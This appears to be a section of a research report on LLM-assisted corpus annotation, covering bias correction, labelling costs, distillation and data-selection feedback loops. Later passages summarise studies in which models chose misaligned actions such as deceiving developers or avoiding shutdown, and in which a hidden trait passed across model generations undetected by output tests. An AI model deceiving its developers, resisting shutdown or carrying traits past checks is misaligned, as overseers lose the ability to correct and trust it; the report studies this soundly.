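GPT-4's labels on the entire corpus would be worth about 16 extra human labels, and the original method would lose most of the value of the 500 human labels. When a label is rare, using a model saves a lot of human work only if the model almost never applies that label by mistake.

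Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extends the idea to regressions and to samples in which some texts are more likely to be chosen than others. It first predicts each text's human label from the model's label and any other useful information. It then replaces the label with

corrected value = prediction + (R/π) × (human label − prediction),

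where R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for human labelling. If people check one text in a hundred, each checked text stands in for a hundred, so its prediction error counts a hundred times. The corrected values are right on average however biased the model is, provided that the researcher knows π and no text has a zero chance of being checked. A researcher looking for satire can therefore oversample texts that the model flags, but she must also check some that it doesn't.

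Egami and colleagues tested the method with FLAN-UL2, an open model from Google, and 100 human labels per task. Errors are in percentage points:

| Task | Model accuracy | Average bias, uncorrected | True share inside 95% interval, uncorrected | Same, corrected | Typical error, human labels only | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.0 | 0.6% | 96.2% | 5.0 | 4.3 |
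| Figurative language | 64.0% | 5.5 | 41.2% | 94.3% | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.8 | 0.0% | 94.8% | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The correction removed nearly all the bias, and the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as their stated level implied. But the corrected estimates were only slightly more precise than estimates from the 100 human labels alone, and on toxicity the model's labels added almost nothing. The model is old, and a stronger one should help more.

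All of this treats the human labels as correct. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, handle the common case where ordinary coders label the sample and an expert reviews only part of it. They use the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then use the corrected sample to correct for the model's errors. In simulations and a partly simulated test on Wikipedia comments, this cut the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the texts the expert had reviewed, as long as the coders' labels were informative.

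The target is still whatever label the expert would assign, so for sincerity it is the share of texts that look sincere to her.

### What 21 methods achieved

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human labels. They varied how they chose texts for people to label, which model they used, and whether they analysed the human labels alone, mixed them with model labels, or mixed them and applied a correction. The corrections were design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, a related method that concentrates human labelling on texts the model is likely to get wrong.

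Simply mixing human and model labels left the rate of invented differences at 30% to 38%. The corrections lowered it sharply, and confidence-driven inference reached the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. However, the corrections also raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Choosing the model that did best on the human-labeled sample, instead of always using GPT-4o, reduced the overall risk by about four points.

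On average, the most reliable approach was to ignore the models and analyse 1,000 human labels, which still left an overall risk of about 20%. With only 100 human labels, the rate of false differences fell to around 10%, but small samples seldom show a significant difference of any kind, and even random labels produced a false one only 8% of the time.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in *PPI++* that its intervals always improve on human labels alone. But Baumann and colleagues tested different corrections, and the theoretical guarantees concern large samples. With 100 human labels, a method that must also estimate how the model errs may lose more precision than weak model labels add. A researcher with a strong model and an easy label could well do better than the averages Baumann and colleagues report, which cover tasks ranging from humour to ideology.

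### Why individual labels stay wrong

None of these methods identifies which labels are wrong. In the example with a million posts, the correction lowers the estimated share from 12% to 4% but leaves all 120,000 flags in place. Zephyr's total on hate speech needed no correction, even though more than a quarter of its labels were wrong.

Design-based supervised learning gives every text a corrected value, but that value is meaningful only as part of an average over many texts, not as a better label for the text itself. Suppose a text has a prediction of 0.3 and people check one text in a hundred. If nobody checks this one, its value stays at 0.3. If someone does, the value becomes 0.3 + 100 × 0.7 = 70.3 if the label applies and 0.3 − 100 × 0.3 = −29.7 if it doesn't. Egami and colleagues accordingly list the classification of individual documents among the tasks their method doesn't cover.

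Precision indicates how far to trust a flag (Mistral's on hate speech was 0.408/0.752, or 0.54), but someone has to read the texts or use a better annotator to learn which flags are right. A researcher who needs only a percentage can avoid this work, but anyone who uses the labels to decide which texts to keep will make a wrong decision wherever a label is wrong.

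## The cost of labelling a pretraining corpus

A language model gets most of its training from a pretraining corpus, today usually trillions of tokens of web text. Filtering the corpus's documents by genre or sincerity requires labelling every one, which would cost tens of millions of dollars at a fifth of a cent per document. Builders of such corpora therefore use much smaller models, whose labels sometimes differ from a large model's.

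### Prompting a large model for every page

*ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), a dataset from the San Francisco company Essential AI, contains 23.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They come to 24 trillion tokens, or about 1,000 per document. According to Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2025), in *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in October 2025. At that price, reading the corpus once would cost

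24,000,000 × $1.25 = $30 million.

This covers only the documents themselves. The program also has to send the instructions and definitions with every document, and the model has to write an answer:

| Item | Tokens per document | Cost for the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the document | 1,017 | $30 million |
| Codebook (assumed length) | 1,000 | $29.5 million |
| Bare label (assumed length) | 5 | $1.2 million |
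| Long answer | 791 | $187 million |

The last row uses the average length of answers from Essential AI's annotator model. A discount for repeated text would lower the cost of the codebook. Answer length can affect the total cost more than document length does.

These costs fall in proportion to the model's price. Reading the documents costs $2.4 million for every ten cents per million input tokens, so a model priced at ten cents could read the whole corpus for less than a tenth of the cost of using GPT-5.

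Morin and Marttinen Larsson paid far less because their texts were short. They used GPT-5 to classify uses of the verb "consider" in two centuries of American English, and paid about $104 for 143,933 classifications. In the samples they checked by hand, about 99% of the labels were right. Each prompt contained 100 lines, with only 15 words on either side of the verb. That is enough context to tell "they consider him clever" from "they considered the offer", but it would often be too little to detect irony.

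The two runs used 17.4 million tokens at an average of about $5.95 per million. At GPT-5's prices, that average implies that just over half of the tokens were output, and that output made up about 90% of the cost. The model produced roughly 65 output tokens per line, though each line needed only a number and a label, so most of the output was presumably reasoning.

If GPT-5 wrote 65 tokens per web page too, output would add $15 million to the $30 million for reading, bringing the total to about 0.19 cents per page. A random sample of 100,000 pages would then cost about $190, or a little over $300 with a 1,000-token codebook. Someone who only wants to know how much satire a corpus contains can therefore afford a large model, and should spend most of the budget on human labels to correct the model's errors. Labelling every document makes sense only for selecting documents.

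Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) give a much higher estimate in *LittleLearner*. They wanted to train a model only on text suitable for American elementary schools, and started from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. They put the cost of labelling all of it at about $46 million, using the price of Google's Gemini Flash. But FineWeb-Edu has only 1.27 trillion tokens by Essential AI's count, and reading that many with GPT-5 would cost $1.6 million.

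The estimate works out at $36 per million tokens of text, so reading each document once can account for very little of it. A long prompt could explain some of the rest, since Li and colleagues based theirs on national curriculum standards. Long answers or a larger version of the corpus could also contribute. The $46 million and $30 million figures therefore aren't comparable.

### Seconds per text

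Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues timed their models as they labelled parliamentary speeches by topic. The fine-tuned classifier took 0.02 seconds per speech, most of the prompted models took between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, and GPT-5 took 5.5 seconds. At these speeds, labelling 23.6 billion texts one at a time would take the classifier 15 years, most of the prompted models between 450 and 1,050 years, and GPT-5 more than 4,000 years.

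In practice many machines would share the work, so the ratios matter more than the totals. Even the ratios are rough, because some of the models ran locally and others through a provider's interface. Putting many texts in one prompt also saves time. GPT-5 took about 1.5 seconds per line when Morin and Marttinen Larsson gave it 100 lines at a time, but with 200 lines per prompt the labels got worse after about the hundredth.

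Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues describe most of the prompted models as three to seven times slower than the classifier, but by their own figures these models are 30 to 70 times slower. Three to seven would be right if the classifier took 0.2 seconds, so the error is probably a misplaced decimal point.

Evidence from another project suggests that the 0.02 seconds is right and the ratio is wrong. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, ran a classifier built on the same kind of model over a collection of 21 billion documents in 36,700 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), or about 0.006 seconds per document. Even if they labelled only a third of the documents, the time was under 0.02 seconds each. Processing many documents together makes such a classifier faster, so the comparison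 isn't exact, but 0.2 seconds looks much too slow.

### How distillation works

Distillation combines the two kinds of annotator. A large model, called the teacher, labels a sample of the corpus. A small model, called the student, learns to reproduce those labels and then labels everything else. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, did this with a system called WebOrganizer, which gives each web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats:

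1. The researchers drafted the categories, had Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters apply them to sample pages, and revised them after reading the results. For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because models were unsure which to choose.
2. They prompted the teacher with a page's address, up to 50,000 characters of its text, and the definitions in random order under the letters A to X. The prompt also included five worked examples, so this was not zero-shot annotation.
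3. The teacher's answer began with a single letter. The researchers recorded the probability of every letter at that point, not just the most likely one.
4. They trained a student with 140 million parameters on a million labels from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, then on 80,000 labels from the 405-billion-parameter one.
5. The student labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

The cheap labels in the fourth step train the student classifier on a wide variety of pages, and the expensive ones then improve its predictions. Wettig and colleagues report that training in two stages made the classifier more accurate.

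The probabilities from the third step also help. Suppose the teacher gives a page 0.55 for personal blog, 0.35 for nonfiction writing and 0.10 for news. A single label would teach the student that the page is simply a blog. Training on the probabilities usually means minimising

loss = −Σ p(label) × log q(label),

where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. The loss is lowest when the two match, so the student also learns that the page is a borderline case.

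Distillation can't recover distinctions that the categories leave out. WebOrganizer puts short stories, novels, poems and song lyrics under creative writing, which helps with finding fiction, but its audio transcript category includes both films and court hearings, so invented dialogue can share a label with testimony. Editorials and memoirs share another label with obituaries. There is no format label for satire, so a satirical report would probably end up among the news articles.

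### Where the savings come from

Essential AI used a larger student model and many more labels. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, labelled 104.6 million documents in 12 categories covering topic, document type, difficulty and text quality. Essential AI then trained the student, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on a sample of these labelled documents and used it to label the full corpus.

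The speed of different set-ups shows how much each change saved:

| Model | Prompt | Tokens in the answer | Documents per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | Full | 791 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Full | 791 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Full | 51 | 50.9 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | None | 51 | 70.3 |

Making the model 64 times smaller made it only 3.6 times faster. Shortening the answer then made it another ten times faster, and dropping the prompt made it 1.4 times faster again. A version that scored the labels directly, without writing any text, would have reached 189 documents per second.

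Labelling the corpus took the student about 90,000 GPU-hours, or roughly a week on 512 GPUs. At its measured speed, the teacher would have taken 4.7 million GPU-hours, or more than a year on the same machines. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $180,000 for the student and $9.4 million for the teacher. Labelling the sample adds at least 21,000 GPU-hours. Essential AI may have labelled more than it needed, because training on about a seventh as much text gave similar agreement.

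Dropping the prompt makes the label definitions harder to change, because the student learns them in training. If a researcher later decides that "opinion" should exclude product reviews, she can change one line in the teacher's prompt, but she has to relabel a sample, retrain the student and rerun it on the corpus to make the same change there.

### Agreement with the teacher and its errors

Essential AI measured how well teacher and student agreed with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2,017 random documents. An annotator could give up to two labels per category, and two annotators agreed if they had at least one label in common. These are some of the kappas:

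| Category | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Document type, broad | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Document type, fine | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Educational level | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Reasoning depth | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Technical correctness | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Missing content | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Errors in extracting the text | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Mean of all 12 categories | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The mean kappa barely fell, but only because large losses and gains nearly cancelled out. On a separate set of science and technology documents, it fell from 0.74 to 0.73. Agreement on document type held up well, which is encouraging for genre. Before training on the teacher's labels, the small model's kappa was 0.00, so its later agreement came from that training.

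A student model can agree with other models better than its own teacher does, possibly because some of the teacher's mistakes are random. A student trained on millions of labels learns the teacher's general tendency and loses some of the noise. But it still learns the teacher's consistent mistakes, because nothing in the labels distinguishes them from correct patterns.

Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, tested this against human labels on 14 tasks from published social science. They trained small classifiers on 1,000 labels from either GPT-4 or people, and scored them on another 1,000 texts that people had labelled. The table gives medians over the tasks for BERT:

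| Annotator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| BERT trained on GPT-4's labels | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| BERT trained on human labels | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The F1 scores are close, but GPT-4 and its student flag too many texts, while the classifier trained on human labels flags too few. Recall divided by precision gives the number of texts flagged for each text that really carries the label, which is about 1.6 for GPT-4, 1.5 for its student and 0.8 for the classifier. These figures are rough because the medians for precision and recall can come from different tasks, but the student seems to have inherited GPT-4's tendency to over-label. Pangakis and Wolken warn that training on a model's labels would magnify such biases rather than offset them.

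BERT was also a favourable case. RoBERTa's median F1 was 0.42 with GPT-4's labels and 0.55 with human ones.

Essential AI's comparison can't reveal a bias like this if GPT-4o and Claude share it, because these kappas use no human labels. The company ran one check that doesn't depend on another model's labels. It listed 42 mathematics sites that people had vetted and counted how many of their pages the labels would retrieve. The teacher's labels retrieved 98.0%, and the student's retrieved 97.6% in a fresh sample, while keeping only about 0.5% of the web.

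A similar test would work for satire, using a list of satirical sites hidden from the annotator. It would measure only the share of satire that the annotator identifies, so measuring false alarms would require a second list of sites with angry but earnest columns.

### What faster classifiers lose

Even a student with half a billion parameters is slow if researchers want to try many labels. In *Unlocking Latent Value* (June 2026), Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues added two categories to Essential AI's list. Timeliness describes how quickly a document's information goes out of date, and cultural specificity describes how closely its content is tied to a place or culture. They had Qwen2.5 label 14 million documents and distilled the labels into a half-billion-parameter student, as before.

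They then trained a still smaller classifier, with 73 million parameters, that takes an embedding of the text as input instead of the text itself. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts get similar lists. A separate model computes the embedding once from the first 512 tokens, and the researchers can reuse it for every new set of labels. This classifier processed 50 times as many documents per second as the half-billion-parameter student.

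The classifier's accuracy was 7.5% lower overall. It fell by only 2.1% on timeliness and 2.6% on cultural specificity, but by 17.4% on fine document type. Varshney and colleagues explain that the opening paragraphs usually show how timely a document is, while its type depends on the whole text. If their pages are about as long as Essential-Web's, the classifier misses half of the average page.

The embedding itself may be part of the problem. When Wettig and colleagues used another model's embeddings to sort their corpus into 24 clusters, the clusters overlapped much more with topic (0.46) than with format (0.13), on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A recipe and a restaurant review may therefore get similar embeddings because both are about food. If so, reading the whole page wouldn't fully solve the problem. Document type also has more possible labels than timeliness,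 which makes an exact match harder.

A cascade saves money by running an expensive classifier only on documents that pass a cheap one. Li and colleagues first removed documents with too many words that children learn late. They then filtered the rest with FastText, a very fast classifier based on words and short phrases, and gave the remaining documents, about 266 million, to a classifier that costs 50 times as much to run.

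How much a cascade saves depends on how well the cheap classifier separates the texts. Essential AI trained a simple FastText classifier to find mathematics. At a strict setting it kept 3.8% of the documents but found only 74.6% of the pages from the vetted sites. At a loose setting it found 98.5%, but kept 47.9% of the documents. If the second stage costs 50 times as much as the first, then for every 50 units it would cost to run the second stage on everything, the strict cascade costs

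1 + 50 × 0.038 = 2.9

and the loose one

1 + 50 × 0.479 = 25.

The strict version is 17 times cheaper than using the expensive classifier throughout, but it loses a quarter of the mathematics before the text reaches that classifier. The loose version loses very little but only halves the cost. Mathematics should be an easy case because it has its own symbols and vocabulary, which a deadpan joke lacks.

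### Why sincerity may suffer more

None of these projects labelled sincerity or irony, so any conclusion about those two labels is an inference from results on other labels. There are several reasons to expect a loss at least as large as the loss on document type.

A single sentence may be the only sign that an article is satire, as in the earlier example of the minister and the roundabout. If that sentence comes late, a classifier that is given only the first 512 tokens will miss it. Embeddings could also cause a classifier to miss satire in short texts, because a satirical column about pensions may have nearly the same embedding as an earnest one.

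The student also has few examples of rare labels to learn from. If half a percent of pages are satirical, a set of 80,000 teacher labels contains about 400 examples of satire, some of which may be mislabelled. Using the teacher to search for more would tend to find the kinds of satire it already recognises.

Preparing the corpus can remove evidence before any annotator sees it. Burchell and colleagues, for instance, discard comment sections and boilerplate (menus, footers and other text outside the main content). This makes sense for training a language model, but a notice that a site publishes satire could easily disappear with the footer. Including the page's address in the prompt, as WebOrganizer does, would restore some of that information.

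Some of the loss is avoidable. WebOrganizer's student can read 8,192 tokens, enough for most web pages, and Essential AI's half-billion-parameter student agreed slightly more with GPT-4o and Claude on fine-grained document type than its teacher did. The large drop occurred only when Varshney and colleagues replaced the text with an embedding of its opening. A student that reads whole pages may therefore be worth the extra cost for labelling sincerity, if the teacher's labels are good enough to copy.

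### Training on human labels

The HPLT project avoided a language-model teacher altogether. Burchell and colleagues used a classifier that several of them had helped to develop earlier, trained on web pages with human register labels. Its scheme has 25 classes in nine main categories. It gives each class a separate score, so a page can have several labels or none. With a threshold of 0.4, the English part of the corpus looks like this:

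| Register | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Informative description | 27.1% |
| Several labels | 23.6% |
| Narrative | 18.1% |
| Informative persuasion | 10.8% |
| Interactive discussion | 6.5% |
| Opinion | 5.4% |
| Machine translation | 3.3% |
| No label | 2.5% |
| How-to | 1.8% |
| Lyrical | 0.5% |
| Spoken | 0.2% |

The 5.4% for opinion covers only documents with no other label. Some of the documents with several labels probably contain opinion too, so the share that the classifier marks as opinion could be from 5.4% to 29.0%. Selecting only the documents labelled solely as opinion might miss most of the opinion in the corpus. The range for narrative is 18.1% to 41.7%. Narrative isn't the same as fiction, since a news report or a travel diary also tells a story.

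These shares depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would leave more documents without a label and fewer with several. Burchell and colleagues publish the scores with the labels, so users can choose their own threshold without running the classifier again. The classifier's errors also affect the shares, and correcting for them would require a human-labelled sample from this corpus.

The classifier reached an average micro-F1 of 77% on the five languages it was trained on and 66% on 11 others. The project applied it to languages among the 100 that the underlying model covers, so nobody had measured its accuracy on most of them. A prompted model might be more accurate on those languages but would cost far more to run.

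Morin and Marttinen Larsson estimate that a person needs at least ten seconds to classify one line, so labelling their data by hand would have taken 400 hours. A web page takes longer. At two minutes each, 10,000 pages would take about 330 hours, which is feasible for a large project and has to be done only once per set of labels. This is worthwhile for register, because competent readers can usually judge it from the page. For sincerity, the same work would produce a classifier of what seems sincere to readers, unless the project also tracked down the writers and asked them.

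## When a model selects the data its successors learn values from

A developer who has labelled a corpus by genre and sincerity can use the labels to choose training data. If she wants the next model to learn what people value, she might keep the texts that the annotator model calls sincere and drop those it calls satire, role-play or quotation. Repeating this with each new model creates a loop:

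1. An annotator model labels a corpus.
2. The developer uses the labels to keep, drop or up-weight texts (up-weighting means showing a text to the model more often).
3. A successor model trains on the result.
4. The successor labels the next corpus.

An error in the first step can then lead to more errors in the next round. Suppose the annotator labels a quarter of the earnest arguments against compulsory work as jokes. The successor trains on fewer earnest arguments, so it may be even more likely to mislabel such arguments as jokes when it annotates the next corpus. None of the studies below runs all four steps, so the evidence for this feedback comes only from single steps.

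### Selection changes the successor

Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, tested how the genre of the training text affects a model. They used English text from the HPLT corpus, whose register labels come from the human-trained classifier described in the previous section. They compared 19 models with 1.71 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Most of the models saw a single register or a mix of a few. These are some of the average accuracies over nine standard benchmarks:

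| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instructions, descriptions, instructive-informational texts and opinion | 47.5% |
| The same mix without opinion | 46.6% |
| Random sample of the whole corpus | 45.7% |
| Opinion only | 44.7% |
| Narrative only | 44.1% |
| Discussion forums only | 43.1% |
| News only | 41.8% |
| Lyrics and poems only | 35.8% |

The differences between single registers are too large to be noise, so selecting by genre clearly changes a model. The benefit of opinion text is less certain. Myntti and colleagues call it key to high performance, but adding it to the mix raised the score by only about one point, and they trained only one model per dataset. The ranking also depends on how they average the scores. One benchmark covers 57 subjects, and if each subject counts as a separate test, the model trained only on informational text scores slightly higher than the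 one trained on the mix with opinion (33.4% against 33.2%).

None of the nine benchmarks measures values, but a developer who chose registers by these scores would still change the evidence about values in the training data. Adding forum discussions to a mix that already contained opinion and narrative lowered its score from 47.2% to 46.4%, so she might leave out forums, which are one of the places where ordinary people argue about what matters to them.

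Selection can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered text, and another on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and misbehaving for the other.

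The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with a choice between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. They took the scenarios from articles about AI safety and from a textbook. The synthetic documents covered the article scenarios but not the textbook ones. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any further training:

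| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model had only a slight preference for the aligned action, and the one trained on documents about misbehaving AI had no overall preference. Filtering produced a moderate preference, and the documents about well-behaved AI produced a strong one. That strong preference extended to the textbook scenarios, so the model hadn't simply memorised answers.

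The effect also persisted after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with added documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered data. Adding such documents only in the last 1% of the original training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout (without that instruction, the models chose the misaligned action 15.2% and 13.2% of the time, respectively). An annotator that selects text for that last 1% could therefore influence a model greatly with little data.

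The study by Tice and colleagues used small models and only one training run per condition, and choosing between two written options is an easy test. Language models also wrote the scenarios, their answers and the synthetic documents, and GPT-5.2 checked the scenarios. The results therefore partly measure agreement with what current models classify as aligned. The paper shows some debatable cases, including one in which the "aligned" AI shares safety information through a channel it has no permission to use.

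The filter also differs from the annotators in this report because it was a blocklist, so it could not tell a forecast from a film plot. It removed general discussion of AI as well as negative mentions of non-human minds, including science fiction characters such as HAL 9000, and flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The experiment can't show which of these texts mattered. It also can't show whether a model discounts what it recognises as fiction, because the synthetic documents mixed science fiction and film summaries with news articles and research papers. If models do discount fiction, a developer might be able to label novels as fiction instead of removing them.

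### The base model affects the judge

A model's choice of training data can influence how its successors choose data only if training data also affects how a model judges text. Reward models, which score a chatbot's replies so that training can favour the better ones, provide indirect evidence that it does. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model, called the base model, on people's choices between pairs of replies.

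In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared the ranks of words about agency (such as "success" and "skills") and words about communion (such as "friends" and "family").

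Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Christian and colleagues describe the difference as a medium effect (a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the averages are about 0.4 standard deviations apart). Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers (3.7 against 2.3 on average), while the Gemma-based ones had five communion words and no agency words.

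To rule out differences in the human preference data as the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stabilised. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma models still differed after more than 630,000, possibly because that team used a method that preserves more of the base model.

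The same preferences appeared in the base models before any training on human comparisons. This supports the title's claim that reward models inherit them, but it doesn't show that the selection of training text caused them, because Llama and Gemma differ in much more than their data. Ranking one-word answers is also very different from deciding whether a post is sincere. A model that ranks "freedom" above "love" might label sincere posts about both equally well.

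The two studies still make the fourth step plausible. Tice and colleagues changed a model's choices by changing its training text, and Christian and colleagues traced differences in judgment to the base model. A direct test would be to train two models on differently filtered corpora and compare their errors on the same human-labelled texts.

### When the filter also grades the result

Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. It will close at the end of 2026. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) sorted 223 papers by how they used the API. Of these, 29 used it to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. Researchers also used its scores as training labels for other systems, then evaluated those systems against Perspective.

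In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it flags African American English and reclaimed slurs too often. Filtering with it therefore removes too much of this text, and a model trained on what remains will probably be worse at understanding or writing it. If developers then evaluate that model with Perspective, this lost ability can improve its toxicity score.

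Suppose 5% of a model's replies are abusive and another 5% are harmless but in a dialect that the tool wrongly flags. The tool reports 10% toxicity. After filtering, 1% of the next model's replies are abusive and 1% are in the dialect, so the tool reports 2%. Half of this eight-point drop comes from having fewer harmless replies in the dialect, but the score doesn't show that.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that such errors become "invisible at both ends", which is true for someone who relies only on Perspective. Researchers discovered the biases by comparing its scores with human labels and with texts they knew to be harmless, so the problem is the lack of an independent check, which is fixable. Hartmann and colleagues also acknowledge that their case for a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence and their survey of papers. They did not measure how much filtering with Perspective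 harmed any particular model.

The same arrangement would be worse for sincerity, which is harder to check independently. A developer could filter a corpus with an annotator model, train a successor on it, and then use the same annotator to score the successor's text for sincerity. If the annotator misclassified dry humour as insincerity, the successor would score higher for using less of it. ContentBench has a milder version of this risk because its reference labels came from models.

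Changes in the tool can also look like changes in the models. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a set of prompts with a later version of Perspective. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, and rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known benchmark.

### A trait that lasted ten generations

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a harmless trait across successive models. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. A filter kept only answers made of digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on these numbers, had it produce numbers for the next copy, and so on for ten generations.

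When asked to choose an animal, the owl-trained model mentioned owls in every answer, while the original Qwen model mentioned them in none of 300. The owl-trained model's successors never saw the word "owl" in training, but across three lines of models, 55.6% of the first successors' answers mentioned owls, as did 21.1% in the tenth generation. Researchers call this kind of hidden transfer subliminal learning.

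A test of outputs can also miss the trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt (the standing instruction that opens each conversation), the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls. But their internal activations were still shifted from the original model's in the same direction as those of the owl-trained models. Similarly, an annotator that looks unbiased under one prompt could be biased when it labels a corpus under another.

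The results may overstate how reliably traits persist. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lines because the filter left plenty of their data. In a fourth line, the first model answered mostly in words, so the filter discarded nearly everything and the trait died out. All the models started from the same base, and most earlier attempts to pass traits between different base models through numbers had failed. The trait also weakened over the generations, so the experiment is evidence that traits can persist but not that they grow stronger.

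More importantly, this involves training on model-written text, while the loop described above selects human text. A model that only selects text can make a view rare or remove it, but it can't introduce a new view or add a sentence that no person wrote. It also writes no numbers or phrases that could carry a hidden trait. The pattern of its choices could conceivably carry one, but Vo and colleagues didn't test this.

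### How a small preference compounds

A simple model shows what repeated selection can do to human text. Suppose 20% of the texts in a corpus express some view, and the annotator keeps them at 0.8 times the rate of the others. This doesn't require an extreme bias. If it wrongly discards 24% of the sincere texts with the view and 5% of the others, the ratio is 0.76/0.95 = 0.8. After one filtering, the view's share is

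(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8) = 0.167.

Odds are easier to use for repeated filtering. The odds of the view start at 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, and each filtering multiplies them by 0.8. After five successive filterings of the same corpus, they are

0.25 × 0.8⁵ = 0.082,

which is a share of 0.082/1.082, or 7.6%.

This assumes that each round of filtering discards more texts at the same ratio. Running an unchanged annotator twice with the same rule would discard almost nothing the second time, because everything left has already passed. The loss compounds if each new annotator makes new mistakes or if the developer sets a stricter threshold each time.

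If she returns to the raw corpus for every new model, the losses don't accumulate. Each filtering starts from 20% and ends at 16.7%, as long as the annotator's preferences stay the same. But the annotator is now a successor trained on filtered text, so its preferences may have shifted.

To include a shift, suppose that the annotator's ratio depends on how common the view was in its own training data. In a strong version, the ratio is proportional to that share. An annotator trained on text with 16.7% instead of 20% would then have a ratio of 0.8 × 16.7/20 = 0.67. In a weak version, only half of the ratio responds, so it falls to 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 16.7/20) = 0.73. The table gives the view's share in the training data of each generation, in percent:

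| Generation | Same corpus filtered again | Raw corpus, no shift | Raw corpus, weak shift | Raw corpus, strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 13.8 | 16.7 | 15.5 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 16.7 | 15.1 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 16.7 | 14.9 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 16.7 | 14.9 | 10.0 |

The share settles at 14.8% if the shift is weak, but keeps falling towards zero, more and more slowly, if the shift is strong. So if the developer keeps the raw corpus, the outcome depends on how strongly training data affects labelling, which none of these studies measured.

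Even the direction of the shift is uncertain. Tice and colleagues found that, after post-training, a model trained on more text about misbehaving AI chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model. They suggest that post-training can correct bad behaviour more easily if the model has already been trained on examples of it. A successor trained on less text expressing a view might likewise become more tolerant of that view, or not change.

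*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyses a related loop in which models write the text. A model's owner selects some of its outputs for training, and the public then selects among the new model's outputs by sharing and upvoting them. Each side is more likely to choose text it rates highly. When there are many texts to choose from, a fixed difference in ratings multiplies the odds by about the same factor every round, as in the first column of the table.

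If this selection continues forever, provably only the texts that both the owner and the public rate highest remain, provided that they share any favourites. Even complete agreement between them therefore doesn't protect variety. If they share no favourites, the owner's preferences determine which texts remain, and the public can only choose among those.

The proofs assume that selected model-written text eventually far outweighs the original data, and that each model reproduces its training data perfectly. The first assumption doesn't hold if a developer keeps returning to a large human corpus. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), a later theory paper, examines retraining with several preferences at once.

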